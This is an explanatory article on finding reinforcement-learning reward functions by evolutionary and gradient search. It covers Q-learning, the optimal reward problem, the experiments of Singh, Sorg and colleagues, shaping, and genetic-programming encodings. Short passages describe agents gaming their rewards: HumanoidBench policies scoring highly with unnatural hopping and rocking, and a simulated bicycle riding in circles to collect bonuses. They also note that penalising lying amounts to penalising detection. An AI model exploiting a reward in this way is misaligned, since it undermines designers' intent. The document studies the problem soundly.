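# Searching for reward functions by artificial evolution and meta-learning

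## Two nested searches: evolution sets the drives, learning finds the behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal called the reward. People usually write the reward function, the rule that produces this number at each step, by hand. Since the early 1990s, some researchers have instead used a second program to search for it. This program tries many reward functions, trains learners with each, and keeps the ones whose learners do best by a separate measure of success. The search may imitate biological evolution, follow gradients, or test candidates generated by a language model. It has a precedent in animals, whose drives evolved by natural selection over many generations and who learn much of their behaviour within one lifetime.

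### Reinforcement learning in outline

The learner is the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each time step the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a reward, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes as a single number indicating how well the agent is performing. The agent's policy is its way of choosing actions: for every state, an action or a set of probabilities over actions. Learning adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

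G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A value function estimates the agent's expected return from a given state.

Suppose a small fruit-eating animal's brain produces a reward of 1 when it tastes something sweet and 0 otherwise. A fig tree stands on the far side of a stream, so the animal must walk from its den to the bank and from the bank to the tree. On the first day it wanders until it happens on the tree and eats. Nothing at the den or the bank has ever tasted sweet, so the reward alone doesn't indicate which way to go the next morning, and the animal relies on its value function for that.

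Q-learning, a common and simple algorithm, shows how. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After every step it moves that estimate part of the way towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, s′:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, b) ]

The maximum runs over the actions b available in s′, and α sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, all estimates start at zero and each trip ends with the meal. Three trips along the same path then give these estimates:

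| | Den: walk to the bank | Bank: walk to the tree | Tree: eat |
|---|---|---|---|
| After trip 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After trip 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After trip 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| After very many trips | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The estimate spreads backwards from the meal, one place further on each trip, until the animal heads for the stream as soon as it leaves the den. The animal also has to try other directions sometimes, or it will never find a better tree. A Q-learning agent usually does this by acting at random on a small fraction of its steps.

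### Fitness, reward and learned value

Three quantities in the fig-eater's life are easy to confuse. Fitness is its reproductive success. In an artificial search, the counterpart is a fitness function, the designer's score for an agent's behaviour over its whole lifetime, meaning the entire span of its learning. The agent need not have access to this score. Reward is the number the fig-eater's brain produces when it tastes something sweet. Value is its learned estimate of future reward.

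Fitness, reward and value can each occur without the others. An animal may find a sweet liquid rewarding even though it has no calories and adds nothing to fitness, and get no reward from a bland leaf that nourishes it. If monkeys strip the fig tree overnight, the path to it still has a high value in the morning, although it no longer leads to a reward. The value falls after a few wasted trips, but the reward function doesn't change, so the next fig will taste as sweet as the last.

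Psychologists have older terms for part of this, primary and secondary reward. A primary reward affects an animal from birth, through mechanisms that evolved because the reward mattered to reproduction. A secondary reward becomes rewarding by predicting a primary one, as the sight of the stream bank comes to do for the fig-eater. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis match the output of a reward function to primary reward and the value function to the basis of secondary reward. They also note that psychologists usually use "reward" to mean an object, such as a piece of food, whereas in reinforcement learning it means a signal, which may or may not follow from an object.

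Barto and colleagues propose that evolution and learning are both useful because they capture different kinds of regularity. Sweetness goes with energy in every forest where the fig-eater's ancestors lived, so a fixed reward for sweetness is useful to all of them. The position of the tree differs from one forest to the next, so each animal has to learn it.

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) illustrates this division with simulated agents living on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners changed from one lifetime to the next. Fitness was the number of time steps on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking did not raise fitness directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The best reward function in the search gave a hungry agent less reward if it was also thirsty, which helped on every grid. Q-learning then found the route between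 food and water on the agent's own grid.

Taste in real animals shows evolution altering the fixed part. Most mammals eat sugars avidly, but cats are indifferent to them, and *Functional Analyses of Bitter Taste Receptors in Domestic Cats (Felis catus)* notes that one of the genes for the cat's sweet receptor no longer works. Birds lost the same gene early in their history, which *The avian taste system* relates to their descent from carnivorous dinosaurs. *Synergism, Bifunctionality, and the Evolution of a Gradual Sensory Trade-off* describes how hummingbirds, which live largely on nectar, regained the ability to sense sugar when their savoury receptor changed to respond to sugars as well as amino acids. *Role of feeding specialization in taste receptor loss* (Wolsan and Sato, 2022) warns that diet's part in such losses is controversial and misunderstood. The genes are also evidence only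 about the sensor. A broken receptor removes one input to the reward function, which is different from a change in how strongly the brain responds to that input.

### Rewards inside the body

Singh and colleagues point out that the usual diagram of reinforcement learning, in which reward arrives from the environment with the new state, is misleading for animals, because objects such as figs don't emit reward signals. They divide the environment into an external part, which is the world outside the skin, and an internal part. The internal environment consists of bodily systems, such as the dopamine system, that belong to the animal but lie outside the part of it that learns and decides. A "critic" in the internal environment computes the reward and sends it to the learning part. An animal can't simply decide that bark tastes sweet, for example, because the critic lies outside the agent's boundary,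 which encloses only what the agent can change at will.

Psychologists call behaviour intrinsically motivated when an animal or person does it for its own sake, as in play or exploration. All rewards arise inside the agent, so their origin doesn't distinguish intrinsic rewards from extrinsic ones. The sources of their inputs don't separate them cleanly either. The reward for food depends on an object outside the animal and on how full its stomach is, and a reward for curiosity depends on outside events and on how well the animal could predict them.

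Barto and colleagues also reject a second definition, which equates intrinsic reward with secondary reward, so that a child explores because exploring led to food in the past. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to link exploring with anything. On this account, the reward for exploring is primary, built in by evolution like the reward for food, and extrinsic and intrinsic reward differ in degree. Extrinsic reward attaches to behaviour that serves fitness directly, such as eating, while intrinsic reward attaches to behaviour that serves it only indirectly, such as handling objects or looking into unfamiliar places. The terms have that sense from here on.

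### The two loops

An artificial search for rewards copies this arrangement with two nested loops. In the inner loop, a single agent learns during its lifetime under a given reward function. The outer loop searches over reward functions. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Cheng and Jin, 2023) describes the same structure for evolutionary methods in general, with evolution as the outer loop and the interaction of agent and environment as the inner one.

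1. Propose a set of candidate reward functions, for instance at random.
2. For each candidate, create fresh agents that have learned nothing yet. Place them in the selection environments, the ones set aside for scoring candidates, and let each agent learn for one lifetime under that reward function.
3. Score every lifetime with the fitness function and average the scores for each candidate.
4. Select the candidates with the highest averages.
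5. Vary them to produce new candidates, by altering parts at random (mutation) or by combining parts of two (crossover).
6. Return to step 2, and stop when the computing budget runs out or the scores no longer rise.

The result is a searched reward. If the search finds the candidate whose learners reach the highest expected fitness, that candidate is the optimal reward function for the set. Searches differ most in steps 1 and 5. Barto and colleagues scored a fixed grid of candidates one after another, without variation, while gradient methods calculate which small change to the reward would raise fitness instead of varying it blindly.

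The agents in step 2 learn only from the reward, and fitness is used only in step 3. In a more familiar use of artificial evolution, the outer loop selects policies directly, and the individuals need not learn at all. That kind of search has to find the route to the fig tree itself, whereas a search over rewards only has to find a reward for sweetness, because the agents then learn the route.

Starting each generation with fresh agents takes a lot of computation. Discussing searches over learning settings, Bai and colleagues call a method Darwinian if each generation learns from scratch and Lamarckian if it inherits what its parents learned, and they note that Darwinian methods throw away knowledge. There is a reason to accept this loss when searching for reward functions. An agent that inherited a good policy could score well even under a poor reward function, which would lead the search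 to overrate that function.

A reward function's score also depends on the learner. Barto and colleagues tried each reward function with several combinations of step size and exploration rate and recorded the best result, so that none would fail just because the learning settings suited it badly. The ranking might still have been different with another learning algorithm.

### Why not write the reward by hand?

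A reward function is a very small part of a program but has a very large effect. The essay *We need a field of Reward Function Design* gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the signs were swapped, the same program would become extremely good at losing.

Rewards are easy to define for board games because the rules determine who has won. Elsewhere, the designer faces a trade-off between sparse and dense rewards, which *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) sets out. A sparse reward is given only when the agent completes the task. It matches what the designer wants, but an agent that begins by acting at random may never complete the task, and until it does, it can't tell which actions are useful. A dense reward also rewards signs of progress, so the agent can learn from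 nearly every step. But an agent can produce those signs without making progress. For example, a chess program rewarded for each piece it captures may learn to capture pieces but lose the game.

HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, illustrates the dense case with its built-in rewards for walking and crawling. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examined 67 trained policies and found nine that earned more than 75% of the available score under these rewards. Two raters from the research team judged the movement of all nine unnatural. To check whether the training algorithm was to blame, the team wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned comparable scores. Two raters are few, and a scripted exploit does not prove that a learner would find the same one. But the scripts do show that the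 fault lies in the reward function, which gives high scores to movement that nobody would call walking.

Part of the difficulty is that a reward function can respond only to what is detected. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* gives the example of a penalty for lying, which in practice is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, even though the first sounds sensible and the second sounds like a bad idea.

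In practice, designers guess a reward function, train an agent, look at the result and adjust. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) collected accounts of this process for eight publications on self-driving. In all eight, the researchers wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features, then changed the weights or the features until the algorithm learned a policy they found satisfactory. This process, jokingly called "graduate student descent", is already an outer loop in which a person proposes the candidates and judges them by eye. An automated search can try far more candidates, and the designer has to write down the fitness function, which a person tuning by hand leaves unstated. The fitness function can also be wrong, but it can be sparse because it only has to rank whole lifetimes, and no agent has to learn from it step by step.

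There are other ways to obtain a reward function without writing it out. One is to ask people which of two behaviours they prefer and fit a reward function that predicts their answers. Another is to watch an expert and infer a reward function that would explain the expert's actions, although many different ones usually would. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) keeps the hand-written reward and treats it as evidence of what the designer wanted.

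The reasoning behind that last approach also applies to searches. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that designers have particular training scenarios in mind and make sure the reward works in those. When the agent later meets a new kind of terrain, the same reward produces behaviour that nobody wanted. In an automated search, the selection environments take the place of the designer's scenarios, and the search has no information about any others.

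Evolved drives are reputed to hold up better than this because they have served many generations in changing surroundings, though their robustness has limits. A taste for sugar that helped where sugar was scarce can do harm where it is plentiful. It is an open question whether a reward chosen by search is as robust as evolved drives, or fits only the environments, learners and lucky runs used to select it. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) tested part of this question in small grid worlds. The searched reward helped agents with a task that had not been used in the search, but their learning collapsed when they gained a free action that reset the needs on which the reward depended.

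## The optimal reward problem, and why paying for fitness itself can be worse

A search for reward functions already requires a fitness function, but skipping the search and using fitness itself as the reward can produce less fit agents than also rewarding other behavior. In several small simulated worlds where the goal was to eat as much as possible, agents rewarded only for eating ate less than agents also rewarded for opening boxes or for visiting places they had not been to lately.

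### The definition

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define the optimal reward function, r*, as follows (in slightly simplified notation):

r* = argmaxᵣ 𝔼ₑ 𝔼ₕ [ F(h) ],  with r ∈ R, e ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), e⟩

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out.

- h is a history, the full record of what one agent observed and did in its lifetime.
- F is the fitness function, which turns a history into a single number.
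- A is the agent, including its learning algorithm, its settings and its way of representing the world. A(r) is that agent learning under the reward function r, and ⟨A(r), e⟩ is its interaction with the environment e. Chance plays a part in this, so the same agent and environment can produce many histories. 𝔼ₕ is the average fitness over them.
- P is a probability distribution over environments, and 𝔼ₑ is the average over environments drawn from it.
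- R is the set of candidate reward functions. It can include only functions that the agent's own machinery can compute.
- argmaxᵣ picks the candidate with the highest average.

Suppose half the forests in which the fig-eater might be born are dry and half are wet. Under one reward function, its average fitness is 6 in dry forests and 10 in wet ones, which gives a score of 8. Under another, the averages are 3 and 15, which gives a score of 9. The second reward function scores higher, although animals born in dry forests do worse with it.

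One candidate is the fitness-based reward, which adds up over a lifetime to exactly the fitness score. If fitness is the number of offspring, this reward is 1 at each birth and 0 at all other times. Write J(r) for the expected fitness of agents that learn under r, and r_F for the fitness-based reward. If R contains r_F, then

J(r*) ≥ J(r_F)

because r* is by definition the member of R with the highest J. In the same way, the tallest person in a room is at least as tall as anyone else there. No experiment could refute the inequality, and it holds for every other member of R too, so it isn't evidence that searching for rewards is worthwhile. Experiments can only show whether there is a gap between the two sides, and how large it is.

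Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, explains that the guarantee requires the set to contain the fitness-based reward and the comparison to use the same agent in the same environments. The guarantee holds even if the agent discounts future reward while the fitness function counts early and late successes equally. It also applies only to the true maximum. A real search tries a limited number of candidates in a limited number of simulated lifetimes, so its winner is an estimate of r*. Singh and colleagues therefore claim only to have found good reward functions, not the best possible ones.

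### An agent that opens boxes before there is food in them

Singh and colleagues tested the idea in a 6×6 grid that barriers divide into four rooms, with gaps to pass through. Two boxes stand in two of the four corners, and each of the six possible placements is one environment. The agent can move in four directions, open a box or eat. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one time step, then opens fully and the food escapes, so the agent has to eat at once. An open box closes again with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Each meal adds 1 to fitness and leaves the agent satiated for one step, and the agent is hungry the rest of the time.

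The agents learned by Q-learning. The candidate reward functions could depend on the agent's hunger and on the state of the two boxes, but not on its location, so no candidate could reward standing in a particular corner. The search covered about 54,000 reward functions, each with values between −1 and 1, and averaged the fitness for each over 200 sampled environments.

The experiment had two versions. In the "constant" condition, a lifetime lasted 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contained food. In the "step" condition, a lifetime lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000, so no agent could gain any fitness in that half. The step condition is an extreme version of childhood, in which an animal can play and learn but can't yet reproduce.

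These are the winning reward functions, next to the best fitness-based ones:

| Agent and boxes | Constant: best | Constant: best fitness-based | Step: best | Step: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
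| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

All four columns give a high reward for having just eaten. The winners also reward opening a box. In the constant condition, a hungry agent gets 0.1 or 0.2 when a box is half-open, before it has eaten. In the step condition, it gets −0.01 at that moment, which is better than the −0.05 it gets at every other time it is hungry. During the foodless first half, when the agent is always hungry, this difference of 0.04 is the only variation in its reward. The agent therefore learns where the boxes are, how to get from one to the other and how to open them. The fitness-based reward is −0.01 at every step of that half, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another.

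When food appeared at step 10,000, agents with the best reward were ready for it. Their fitness rose at a nearly constant rate from then on, Singh and colleagues reported in their first description of the experiment. Agents with the fitness-based reward gained fitness slowly at first because they still had to discover that opening boxes led to food. The best reward also produced higher lifetime fitness in the constant condition.

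The agents with the best reward also learned to run back and forth between the boxes and eat from both, while those with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box for it to close. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, and the trip to the other box usually takes fewer, so moving between boxes is the better policy in most of the environments.

The search also chose the fitness-based rewards in the table, and their small negative values encourage exploration. A reward of −0.01 at every step, discounted by 0.99, adds up to −1 over an endless future, so the agent's initial estimates, which are close to zero, are too optimistic. Each time the agent tries an action and finds no food, its estimate for that action falls, so untried actions look better and the agent explores. A simpler fitness-based reward, with 0 for being hungry, lacks this effect and did far worse, presumably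 for that reason. If Singh and colleagues had compared the winner only with this simple version, they would have credited box-opening with a gain that comes partly from exploration.

A drive that serves fitness indirectly can also be too strong. Under some reward functions, agents kept both boxes open more of the time than under the winning one, but they didn't stop to eat. In the earlier experiment with food and water in separate corners, Singh and colleagues measured how much less reward an agent got for being hungry and thirsty than for being only hungry. All 3,240 reward functions that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst, but fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only penalties in a narrow range around that value helped.

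The experimenters made several choices that favoured this outcome. They let the reward depend on the state of the boxes so that it could encourage playing with them, and they chose the closing probability so that running between boxes would be worthwhile. The search found how much to reward opening a box, but the experimenters had already supplied the idea that opening boxes might matter. The result shows that the gap can exist, which is all Singh and colleagues needed, but it is little evidence of how often the gap occurs.

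Testing every candidate also takes a lot of computation. Testing 54,000 reward functions in 200 environments each requires more than ten million simulated lifetimes. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) introduced a way to improve the reward during an agent's lifetime instead.

### A planner that keeps returning to an empty corridor

The gap was much larger in a second experiment by Singh and colleagues. A bird lives in a 3×3 grid made of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the far end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at random at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can see a worm only when both are on the same square. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

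This agent doesn't use Q-learning. It builds a model of the world by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state, and at every step it works out the best plan according to that model. Its reward has two parts:

r = β₁ × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. The second part is 0 for an action the agent took there one step ago, 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten. The search adjusts the weights β₁ and β₂. Only their ratio affects this planner's choices, so the search could hold their overall size constant.

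| Reward | β₁ (eating) | β₂ (actions not taken recently) | Mean worms per lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None (the agent acts at random) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

An agent that planned carefully to eat worms ate about one in its lifetime, while an agent that moved at random ate sixty. The planner did worse because of how its model treated what the agent couldn't see.

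1. At first the model contains no food, so every plan is worth zero. The agent breaks ties at random and wanders until it happens on the worm and eats it.
2. Suppose this was in the top corridor. According to the agent's counts, walking to the end of that corridor has always led to a worm.
3. The next worm appears in a different corridor. The agent's state consists of its position, its hunger and whether there is a worm on its own square, so it has no record of having just emptied the top corridor. The best plan under its model is to go back there.
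4. It finds nothing. The estimated chance of a worm falls to one in two, then to one in three after another visit, and so on. It never reaches zero.
5. Elsewhere the estimated chance is exactly zero. The model predicts no worm in places where the agent has never found one, and it assumes that an untried action would leave the agent where it is. Even a very small chance is better than none, so the agent keeps returning to the top corridor. The worm moves only when something eats it, so that corridor stays empty for the rest of the agent's life.

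More time doesn't help. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) ran the same kind of agent for 200,000 steps, and it averaged fewer than two worms.

The best reward breaks the loop because the agent gets less of the second part of the reward each time it returns to the same place, and more for actions it has neglected. The agent therefore searches the corridors one after another for its whole life, as it must when the food keeps moving. Its model is still wrong about where the worms are. The small positive weight on eating also matters, because without it an agent standing on a worm would eat it only by accident, when eating was an action it hadn't tried lately.

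### Bounded agents

The fitness-based reward describes the designer's goal perfectly in this experiment, but it fails because the agent can't pursue that goal well. Sorg and colleagues propose that this is the general explanation. They call an agent bounded if limits on its computing power, memory, model or learning algorithm keep it from the best behaviour, and argue that a reward other than fitness can make up for part of the shortfall.

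An unbounded agent, meaning the best agent that could exist with unlimited computation, achieves the highest possible fitness with the fitness-based reward, so no other reward can improve on it. A bounded agent with the same reward may fall short, and its optimal reward can close some of the gap. Sorg and colleagues measured this gap in the corridors by building an agent that remembers which ends it has checked since its last meal. That agent ate 0.115 worms per step. The forgetful planner ate 0.075 with the best reward, or about 65% as many, and almost none with the fitness-based reward.

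If this explanation is right, the benefit of a searched reward should disappear as the agent's limits are lifted. Sorg and colleagues tested this by letting the bird see the worm but restricting how many steps ahead it could plan. A bird that plans three steps ahead and stands six steps from the worm sees no difference between its options, because none of them leads to food within three steps. The researchers searched for the best reward separately at each planning depth. At depth 0 the agent doesn't plan at all, and the reward made no difference. At depth 8, enough to reach a meal from any square, the fitness-based reward was as good as any other. At depths in between, the searched reward helped a great deal, sometimes at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

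The best reward depends on how the agent is limited. In another of their worlds, two squares in the middle form a dark room, and the agent's location sensor can't tell them apart. An agent with the fitness-based reward kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The candidate rewards here could depend on how badly the agent's model had been predicting each place. The best one heavily penalized going where predictions failed, so the agent went around the dark room and ate 0.090 worms per step, compared with 0.014 under the fitness-based reward.

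Sorg and colleagues then tested that reward in a world that had a large fan instead of a dark room. The fan blew the agent away from the worm in a way its model couldn't represent. The agent ate 0.078 worms per step with the transferred reward, compared with 0.081 with a reward searched for in the windy world itself and 0.034 with the fitness-based reward. In both worlds, the agent couldn't model one spot correctly, so a reward that steered it away from such spots was useful. The test involved only two similar grids, and Sorg and colleagues describe it as small and preliminary.

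They had built these grids to expose a particular weakness, so they also tried a standard problem, in which an agent swings a jointed arm until its tip rises above a line. Fitness depended on how quickly it did so. The agent could represent the arm's position only coarsely, and rewarding the height of the tip helped at every level of coarseness except the coarsest.

### Optimal for which agent?

The definition of r* includes the agent A, so a reward function is optimal only for a particular kind of agent. Changing the agent's lifetime, memory or learning algorithm can change which reward function is optimal, even if the environments and the fitness function stay the same.

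Sorg uses a world with worms in one corner and fish in another to show how sharp the change can be. Eating a worm adds 0.04 to fitness and eating a fish adds 1. The agent can easily learn to eat worms, because it can just stay in their corner. To catch a fish, it has to pick up a worm, carry it past several barriers without eating it and use it as bait. Sorg searched for the best reward at lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. Agents with the best reward got nearly all their fitness from worms at lifetimes up to 25,000 steps, and nearly all of it from fish at lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more. The best fitness-based reward didn't lead to fishing until lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps.

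For lifetimes between about 12,000 and 25,000 steps, an agent has time to learn to fish but not enough time afterwards to benefit from it. The best reward function for these lifetimes strongly rewards eating worms and penalises eating fish, although a fish is worth 25 times as much to fitness. Sorg also let an agent with the best reward function for 25,000 steps live longer. It kept eating worms at the same modest rate, and by step 26,000 an agent with a reward function that favours fishing had overtaken it.

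The best reward also depends on the agent's learning settings. An agent that acts at random more often is more likely to eat its bait on the way to the fish, and the more random its behaviour, the longer its life had to be before a reward for fishing became the better choice.

So a designer who improves an agent may have to search for its reward again. The bonus for neglected actions helped the forgetful planner, but it would not help a planner that remembers which corridors are empty, and might lead it to check them anyway.

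### Why shaping can't do the same job

People were adding extra rewards to help agents learn long before anyone defined the optimal reward problem, and it is well known that these rewards can encourage the wrong behaviour. Sorg recalls that in 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle, with a small bonus for riding towards a goal. Because there was no penalty for riding away, the agent rode in circles and collected the bonus on each lap.

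In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which extra rewards avoid this problem. Their method, potential-based shaping, adds only rewards that leave the best policy unchanged in any environment. Roughly, the agent loses by moving away from the goal whatever it gained by moving towards it, so riding in a circle earns nothing. The extra reward can speed up learning, but a learner that eventually finds the best policy will find the same one with or without it.

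That guarantee is valuable if the agent can reach the best policy, but if it never will, the guarantee rules out the changes that would help most. Both of Singh and colleagues' experiments show this. In the corridors, the agent gets stuck by following the plan that is best under the fitness-based reward and its faulty model. It needs a reward that permanently changes what it does, which shaping can't provide.

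Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for learners of this type, adding a shaping reward is equivalent to starting with different value estimates, which experience gradually overwrites. In the boxes world, shaping could encourage an agent to open boxes early in life, but the encouragement would have to last through up to 10,000 steps without food. If it faded sooner, the agent would stop opening boxes before doing so became useful.

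Giving up the shaping guarantee brings back the risk that an agent will learn to ride in circles, as the bicycle did. In their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to specify what they want done, not how to do it. Singh and colleagues still consider this good advice for anyone writing a reward by hand. Designers can more safely ignore it when they use a search, because each candidate is tested by the fitness that results, and a reward that led to riding in circles would score badly. But the test covers only the agents and environments in the search, while the shaping guarantee doesn't depend on the agent.

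### Hunger and curiosity from the same search

The searches produced extrinsic rewards for eating and intrinsic rewards for opening boxes and trying neglected actions. The procedure treated both kinds the same way, adjusting their values to raise fitness. Singh and colleagues take this as support for their view that the two kinds differ only in degree, and add that, strictly speaking, every reward is indirect. Sex, for example, is closer to reproductive success than childhood play is, but still only predicts it.

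Their account also suggests why curiosity and novelty-seeking seem to depend so much on an animal's internal state. Members of a species live in different environments but have much the same body and brain. A reward based on an internal signal, such as how long ago the animal last did something, can therefore be useful in all of those environments. The best reward in the corridor experiment relied heavily on that kind of signal.

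### The same argument in economics

Economists reached a similar conclusion by asking why people enjoy food and sex for their own sake, when natural selection favours those who leave more descendants. People could instead care only about descendants and treat everything else as a means. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) answer this question in *Information, evolution and utility* with a model of a single decision.

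A person can accept or reject an option, such as a risky opportunity to eat. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce. Its probability is p if the person accepts and q if the person rejects, so the best rule is to accept whenever p is greater than q. The person doesn't know these probabilities and has to estimate them from imperfect signals. Success gives a utility of 1, and the act of eating gives a utility of y, which evolution can set. The person then accepts whenever

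y + (estimate of p) > (estimate of q)

Suppose a meal raises a person's probability of survival from 0.50 to 0.56, but the person misreads the signals and estimates 0.50 with the meal and 0.53 without it. If eating gives no pleasure (y = 0), the person considers only survival and turns down the meal. If eating gives a pleasure of 0.05, the person values eating at 0.55, which is more than 0.53, and eats.

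Samuelson and Swinkels prove that a utility function that rewards only reproductive success is best if people process their signals flawlessly. If people make errors, it is best only by coincidence. The crucial assumption is that evolution can't simply correct people's estimates. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that evolution could make people like carrots a little more just by selecting among small variations in taste, but that it would be far harder to build in an understanding of vitamin A and its effects on health. Nobody could learn the link between a nutrient and healthy births quickly enough by trial and error, either.

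So the pleasure of an action needn't match its value to survival. Evolution has to add pleasure only for the part of the value that people fail to work out for themselves. If they enjoy sex and know that courtship leads to it, courtship needs no pleasure of its own. Samuelson and Swinkels also cite a complementary argument by Robson, closer to reinforcement learning, that people have too few descendants to learn much from their number alone, while meals provide feedback every day.

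The person in this model makes one decision and learns nothing, so the result doesn't depend on the learning algorithms or grid worlds used in the computer experiments. Sorg and colleagues argue that an unbounded agent gains nothing from a reward other than fitness, but in the model of Samuelson and Swinkels, a flawless agent does worse with such a reward. If the true probability of survival is 0.50 with the meal and 0.53 without it, an agent that knows this and gets no pleasure from eating will skip the meal. If eating gives it a pleasure of 0.05, it will eat and lower its chance of survival.

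## Evolutionary search over reward tables, weights and programs

Singh and colleagues found their rewards by testing every combination of allowed values, which is practical only for very simple reward functions. A table of k entries with v possible values each has vᵏ versions. With five values, seven entries give 78,125 candidates, and twenty give about 95 trillion. An evolutionary search tests a tiny fraction of the candidates and uses their scores to choose which to try next. Its designer has to decide how to represent a reward function, how to vary it, how many lifetimes to score it on and which candidates to keep.

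### Ways to write down a reward

Suppose the fig-eater's reward can depend on whether it tastes something sweet and whether its stomach is empty. The simplest encoding is a table with one number for each of the four combinations. A table can represent any reward based on these features, but each extra yes-or-no feature doubles its size, so ten features need 1,024 entries.

A list of weights is much shorter. The reward is then a sum:

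r = w₁ × (1 if sweet, otherwise 0) + w₂ × (1 if stomach empty, otherwise 0)

A weighted sum of ten features needs only ten weights. But a sweet taste adds w₁ to the sum whether or not the animal is hungry, so no choice of weights can make sugar rewarding only on an empty stomach. The designer would have to provide a separate feature for "sweet taste and empty stomach".

A neural network can represent such combinations without that help. In *Learning Synthetic Environments and Reward Networks for Reinforcement Learning*, Ferreira, Nierhoff and colleagues (2022) searched over networks that replace or add to the reward in standard control tasks. The inner loop trained the agent, and the outer loop adjusted the network's weights. But a network has many more weights to adjust, and people can't easily tell from them what it rewards.

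A program needs only one multiplication, sweet × empty. It can also use memory, so the reward can depend on how long ago the animal last ate a fig. People can read a short program. But changing a single operation may alter its output completely, which makes good programs hard to reach in small steps.

The encoding largely determines how the search varies candidates. Weights and networks suit an evolution strategy. In the version that Bai and colleagues describe, the search keeps a best guess, draws a batch of random variants around it, scores them and moves the guess towards the best few. CMA-ES, which Metoyer used in 2026 to search over drives, also adapts how far the variants spread and in which directions. Genetic programming applies mutation and crossover to program code, and a language model can also rewrite the code.

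### Features limit which drives a search can find

Whatever the encoding, a reward function can use only the inputs the designer provides. If the fig-eater has no sensor for bitterness, no search can give it a dislike of bitter leaves. A designer could provide every available feature and let the search find which ones are useful, but each added feature enlarges the space of candidates.

In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) measured how much extra features slow evolution. He used Singh and colleagues' grid world, which has food in one corner and water in another. After drinking, the agent becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step.

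Niekum's candidates were programs for PushGP, a genetic programming system that uses stacks. A program of this kind is a sequence of numbers, inputs and instructions. The computer puts each number or input on a stack, and an instruction takes what it needs from the top and puts its result back. If the stack holds too little, the instruction does nothing, so almost any random sequence still runs. Here is an invented example:

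thirsty, −0.05, multiply, hungry, multiply

This program produces −0.05 when the agent is both thirsty and hungry, and 0 otherwise.

In one version, the programs received only the agent's hunger and thirst, the same inputs as in the earlier search. Agents with the evolved reward gained more fitness over a lifetime than agents with the best reward Singh and colleagues had found, because evolution could use values between the points of their grid. In another version, the programs also received the agent's two position coordinates. This search lagged for about ten generations but then found a slightly better reward. Position may have helped because food and water were always in corners. If so, the same reward would be less useful in a world with food in the middle.

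Niekum also added two or four distractor inputs, each a random whole number from 0 to 4. Progress slowed relatively little, so evolution can work with some irrelevant inputs. But random numbers are easy to reject, since a reward that depends on them is noisy in every lifetime. An input that correlated with food only in the selection environments would be harder to reject, because using it would raise the score there.

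### When a reward search should pay

In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) expect a search for reward functions to be particularly useful when environments vary, when they change during an agent's life, or when lifetimes are short.

If environments vary, a reward function can encode what they have in common, as a taste for sweetness does for the fig-eater. If the environment changes, the agent has to learn again, so a reward that speeds up learning helps after every change. If life is short, an agent that spends half of it finding its first meal can't make up the loss. Given enough time in an unchanging world, an agent with the fitness-based reward may catch up.

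The results fit this account. W. Langdon, who compiles a bibliography of genetic programming, writes in his entry for the paper that the gain in the unchanging world was statistically significant but seemed slight. The gain was larger when the world changed or the agents were short-lived. According to Langdon, the evolved function supplemented the usual reward.

### Evolving a shaping reward

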